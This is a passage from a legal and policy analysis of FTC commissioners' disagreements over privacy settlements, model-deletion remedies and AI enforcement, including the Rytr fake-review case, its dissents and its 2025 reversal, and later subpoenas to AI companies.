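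The remedy became more useful after *AMG* took away the FTC's main route to refunds, because an order to delete a model governs future conduct and involves no money. The law professor Margot Kaminski suggests in Jotwell that Slaughter and Chopra may have been building a replacement for the powers the agency was losing. That may explain why the FTC used deletion more often after the decision, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from, since the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum settlements came earlier.

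The strongest criticism of the FTC's deletion orders is that they can be disproportionate. They have covered anything that came "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025). Under this rule, a company that trains a model on 100 million photos and obtained 1,000 of them illegally must destroy the model, even if those photos made no difference to what it can do. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the gains the wrongdoing caused. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly proportionate in the cases the FTC had brought, but he worries about very large models and about private plaintiffs who could use a small claim to threaten a company's most valuable asset.

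He wants courts and agencies to consider how much the unlawful data contributed, how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a milder remedy would work, such as retraining the model or filtering its output. Everalbum would probably still lose its software under this test, because users' faces were important to building it and the company had misled people to get them. Kaminski objects that it is difficult to work out how much of a model's value came from particular data, and that deletion was attractive partly because it avoided such calculations.

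Christina Lee, whose *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* Kaminski reviews alongside Wilf-Townsend's article, thinks the FTC uses one name for two remedies. In cases like Everalbum, the company got the data wrongfully. In others, the model itself harms people, whatever its origin, and deleting it is more like recalling a dangerous product. Lee's example is the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC accused the pharmacy chain of using face recognition unfairly. Recalls usually allow for milder steps first, such as a warning or a repair. Lee also criticizes the FTC's remedy more generally, because deleting a model can hurt innocent companies that built on it, while the wrongdoer may be elsewhere in the supply chain and lose little.

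Lee's distinction applies to one of Slaughter's own examples, the biased hospital algorithm. Nobody had stolen the data behind it, so her argument about ill-gotten gains gives no reason to delete the algorithm. A repair also removed most of the bias.

Wilf-Townsend noted in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion. The remedy had developed almost entirely through settlements. Holyoak objected to the discrimination theory on the same ground, yet Phillips and Wilson had voted for model deletion. Republican enthusiasm for the remedy may now be fading. In March 2026, Mark Meador, the only commissioner besides Ferguson, called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

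### The Facebook, YouTube and Zoom settlements

The sharpest disputes over remedies came earlier, while Republicans held the majority, and were about how much the FTC should accept from a large company to avoid a trial. All three of these settlements passed 3–2, with Slaughter and Chopra voting against them.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, for breaking a 2012 consent order by misleading users about their control over their information. It also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter. Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She doubted that the penalty would deter a company that earned so much from data, and she objected that the new terms added reviews and certifications without seriously limiting what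 Facebook could collect or share. She also thought the settlement released the company and its executives from too many other claims.

Simons, Phillips and Wilson defended the deal as better than anything they could expect from a court. They argued that a judge might have awarded much less and was unlikely to have redesigned the company's management, and that users would have waited years for any protection. Nobody can test that comparison because the case never went to trial. Slaughter's doubts about deterrence gained some support in May 2023, when the commission alleged that Facebook's parent, Meta, had not fully complied with the new order. That support is limited because the commission then consisted entirely of Democrats and its claim was an allegation rather than a finding.

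The YouTube settlement two months later brought in $170 million, about thirty times the previous record in a children's privacy case. Slaughter wanted YouTube to use its own technology to find children's videos that uploaders had failed to label, and to turn off behavioural advertising on them. Simons and Wilson replied that the labelling system already went beyond what the law required of a platform that hosts other people's videos. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over charges involving the gap Slaughter had pointed to, that it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children. The FTC caught the uploader, as the majority's approach required, but only after the data had been collected.

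Zoom settled with the FTC in November 2020 without paying anything. The FTC had accused it of advertising end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants read a conversation, while keeping keys that could unlock customers' meetings. The company promised a security programme with outside assessments. Slaughter objected that the order addressed security but neglected privacy, and that it did nothing for small businesses and other customers who had paid for Zoom because they believed its claims. The Republican commissioners preferred to protect users immediately rather than spend staff time on relief that a court would probably refuse.

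The Republican commissioners' caution about refunds looks justified, since five months later the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision limited the FTC's power to seek them. It is less convincing on privacy, because a company can agree in a settlement to terms that a court might not impose, as Facebook had done the year before. The FTC could therefore have asked Zoom for a privacy programme without winning a case first.

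## AI enforcement and market studies in 2024 and 2025

When Ferguson and Holyoak joined the commission in spring 2024, its members were still arguing about unfairness in car loan cases. By September they were also arguing about generative AI. On September 25 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. All five commissioners voted for the four cases against companies that had allegedly made false promises about AI (FTC, 2024).

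Three of the four cases were against sellers of online shops or training who promised buyers that AI would help them make large profits. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. Ferguson and Holyoak each wrote a statement supporting the case, and Khan joined Holyoak's. Slaughter had said in 2020 that the FTC could easily pursue unsupported product claims like DoNotPay's under existing law.

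The fifth case, against a small company called Rytr, passed 3–2. Slaughter, Khan and Bedoya voted for it, and Ferguson and Holyoak voted against.

### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 uses, such as emails and story plots. From April 2021, one of these was writing testimonials and reviews. A customer typed a few keywords, chose a tone and a level of "creativity", and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, customers could generate unlimited text.

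The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, gives examples of the generated reviews. A user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review in which a delighted owner said their dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another user, who entered a few words about a roof inspection, received one in which a "roofer by trade" said he had used the company for over two years. Neither user had supplied these details.

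Twenty-four subscribers had each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. In December 2022 one subscriber produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of nearly one a minute. Another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC made two charges. The first relied on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, under which a firm can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The second was unfairness. The FTC argued that fake reviews cost buyers money and take sales from honest businesses, that buyers cannot recognize them, and that the reviews have no offsetting benefits. It said the tool had no, or almost no, "reasonable, legitimate use".

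Five weeks before the Rytr case, the FTC had banned businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, as MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* noted. In the Rytr case, it charged a supplier rather than a buyer. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* called the first charge, a means-and-instrumentalities claim, unusual because the FTC normally pairs such a claim with an allegation that somebody actually deceived consumers.

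Rytr had already withdrawn the review tool, and it settled without paying anything. The order, which the FTC summarized in the Federal Register (2024), would bar it for twenty years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. It could keep selling its other writing tools. The commission approved the final order on December 16, 2024, again by 3–2. Slaughter voted for the case both times, but she, Khan and Bedoya published no statements of their own, so the complaint is the fullest account of the majority's reasoning.

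### The two dissents

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) addressed the means-and-instrumentalities charge against Rytr. The FTC had not accused Rytr itself of misleading anyone, so the case depended on what Rytr's customers might do.

The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case against Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that had falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible for giving retailers the means to defraud shoppers. Ferguson sorted later cases into two kinds. In one, a company supplies something that is deceptive in itself or has no purpose except to help someone violate Section 5, such as mislabelled art or punch boards made for illegal lotteries. In the other, it supplies misleading sales material that someone else repeats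 to consumers, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do.

Ferguson thought Rytr fitted neither description, because it had made no false statements and an honest customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. If a possible illegal use were enough to make a company liable, he argued, the FTC could also sue the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He cited a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by owners of its video recorders, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses.

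Ferguson accepted that the maker of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the tool to break the law. His best evidence was the FTC's own rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The agency had first proposed to hold suppliers liable without this requirement. Commenters objected that this would catch suppliers who had no idea what their customers were doing. In early 2024 the commission, which then had only Democratic members, dropped the provision and proposed a new version that required knowledge or reason to know. In the Rytr case a few months later, the majority did not allege that the company knew or had reason to know that its customers would break the law.

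He also objected on free speech grounds. Rytr's product helps people write, and he thought the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might type a fake review in it. More generally, he thought it was too early for the agency to act aggressively against a technology that neither its critics nor its supporters really understood.

Ferguson conceded that if Rytr's tool really had almost no legitimate use, "then I might agree" with the decision to bring the case. He thought that allegation implausible, partly because the FTC had not identified any published review written with the tool.

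His comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil does not make up facts. Rytr's tool added experiences that customers had never mentioned, so a draft was false unless those details happened to be true or the customer removed them. His point about knowledge is much stronger. The majority might have been able to meet his test. Rytr's records showed tens of thousands of reviews for replica handbags, and anyone there who checked them would have had reason to suspect fraud. But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had checked the records or should have.

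In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) objected to the unfairness charge, arguing that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted even one of the draft reviews. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," she wrote. She asked why Rytr would have offered three versions to compare if, as the majority assumed, customers would post whatever the tool produced. She also noted that the 630 subscribers who generated more than 100 reviews might have done so over months or years.

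Holyoak thought the majority had not weighed the tool's benefits. In her view, it saved time and may have led people to write useful reviews that they would otherwise not have bothered with. Even an invented detail could help, because a dog owner who read in the draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that the shedding had got worse, and write that instead. She also considered a ban on all review services too broad, since any harm would come from customers who misused the tool. As in the Coulter case, she complained that the majority was using a settlement to advance a theory that a court would probably reject.

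The statute covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC did not have to wait for a fake review to appear. It is also hard to think of an honest reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving services. But a few heavy users do not show how everyone else used the tool, and the FTC did not say how many users there were in total. The FTC might have settled for an order that limited reviews per customer or stopped the tool from adding facts the customer had not supplied. The majority did not explain why it needed a complete ban.

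### Slaughter and Holyoak at CES

On January 9, 2025, Slaughter and Holyoak discussed AI at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas, in a session moderated by two former commissioners, Wilson and Julie Brill. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *CES 2025* (2025), reports that they agreed more than the Rytr vote would suggest. Slaughter and Holyoak both thought that the developer of a general-purpose AI tool should not be liable under the FTC Act when other people misuse it without the developer's knowledge or further involvement. They disagreed about how much knowledge or involvement is enough to make the developer liable.

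Slaughter had voted with the majority to hold Rytr liable on the facts of its case. Holyoak still regarded Rytr's tool as neutral and worried that punishing its developer would discourage innovation. She had supported a case against the review platform Sitejabber, but distinguished it from Rytr's because it involved a tool allegedly designed to produce deceptive reviews. Sitejabber had asked shoppers to rate businesses before they received their purchases.

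Slaughter's position at CES was narrower than the theory Ferguson had attributed to the majority, because it would protect the maker of a word processor. Rytr's feature was built specifically for reviews, filled in details on its own, and had no limit on volume. These facts concern the product's design, while Ferguson's test depends on what the company knew or should have known about its customers. Under his test, a company could reduce its risk of liability by never looking at how people use its product, unless courts interpreted "reason to know" broadly.

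Slaughter and Holyoak differed less on other subjects. Both wanted the FTC to keep suing companies that use AI to commit fraud or that make false claims about AI, and Slaughter wanted the agency to refer more of the outright frauds to prosecutors. Both worried about children's use of chatbots. Holyoak suggested a 6(b) study, and the FTC began one in September 2025, a few days after Slaughter lost her seat again.

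A week after CES, the commission's Democratic majority referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging that Snap's My AI chatbot put young users at risk. Ferguson took no part in the vote but wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment.

### The market studies

Ferguson and Holyoak voted with Slaughter to publish two large 6(b) studies but dissented from parts of both.

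Slaughter had supported a study of nine social media and video companies in 2020, and the resulting staff report came out on September 19, 2024. The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish it, and Slaughter was the only one who did not issue a separate statement, according to the FTC. Staff found that some companies responded to deletion requests by removing identifying details and keeping the rest of the data. Almost all let teenagers open accounts without restrictions and collected the same data from them as from adults. Some could not give a full account of what they collected.

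Staff recommended that companies collect only the data they need to provide the service, and that they test their automated systems more rigorously. They also asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law and for legislation on automated systems. The law firm Venable's *Amid Pushback, the FTC Issues Anticipated Report on Data Practices* (2024) pointed out that many of the recommendations to companies went beyond existing law.

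Ferguson voted to publish the report because it "sheds light on the online privacy crisis", and he backed a federal privacy law (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). But he rejected the sections on targeted advertising and AI. He argued that targeted advertising pays for free services, wastes less money than advertising to everyone, and helps small firms challenge large ones. Staff had warned that an advertisement could cause distress, for example by revealing a pregnancy. Ferguson replied that the law rarely compensates people for emotional harm, and that regulators should instead look at how companies collect and keep data. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with his objection to the staff's proposed limit on data collection, which he said would in effect end targeted advertising.

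Staff had called federal AI legislation "badly needed". Ferguson answered that contract, civil rights and credit laws already apply to decisions made by software, and that staff had identified no gap in them. His argument is stronger for intentional discrimination, which he mentioned specifically, than for Slaughter's example of the hospital algorithm, whose makers did not intend to disadvantage anyone. He also distrusted the internal teams that staff wanted companies to strengthen, and blamed such teams for the images of Black and Native American "Founding Fathers" that Google's Gemini produced. He criticized staff for ignoring what he considered political censorship by the platforms.

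Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, praised the factual findings but feared that vague advice about "harmful" AI would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech. She also objected to using a staff document to tell companies what they "should" do, because several of them were already under FTC orders or investigation and might feel obliged to comply. The advice overlapped with the commercial surveillance rulemaking, and she thought the majority was partly trying to build support for that rule outside the public comment process.

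The second study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission, again including Slaughter, voted 5–0 to release it on January 17, 2025. FTC staff found that the large companies had gained shares in revenue and varying rights to be consulted or exercise control. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. Staff also listed possible dangers, such as developers finding it harder to change cloud provider.

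Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from that section and advised readers to skip it. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and pointed out that staff had said they were not analysing the effects on competition. But he wanted the FTC to ensure that large technology companies could not use such deals to control potential rivals. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and suggested studying whether contracts between these companies could also restrict speech.

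The same month, the FTC published early findings on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. According to the FTC, Ferguson dissented and Holyoak joined his dissent.

### What followed

On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. Ferguson and Meador cast the votes; Slaughter and Holyoak had both left. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation, and this was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

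In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners largely adopted the earlier dissents. They recognized that a supplier may be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law. They found that the complaint against Rytr did not support any of these grounds, and that it did not show that injury was likely or that the benefits had been properly weighed.

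They overstated one point when they wrote that the original complaint acknowledged a legitimate use for the tool, creating an editable first draft. The paragraph they cited says only that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. Rytr agreed to the reversal, so nobody defended the old order, and the FTC adopted and abandoned its theory without a court considering it. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it brings another unfairness claim against an AI product.

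The administration also wanted the FTC to help it limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the agency to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The order criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, the kind of harm Slaughter had wanted the FTC to pursue. A policy statement cannot settle whether federal law overrides a state's, because courts decide that question.

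The FTC has continued to investigate AI companies under Section 5. In mid-October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Axios also reported Anthropic's statement that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

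If the FTC finds that a company made false claims about its safeguards, it can bring a deception case like the one against DoNotPay, which all five commissioners supported. Without such claims, the FTC would probably have to rely on unfairness and prove the actual or likely injury that Ferguson and Holyoak found missing in the Rytr case.
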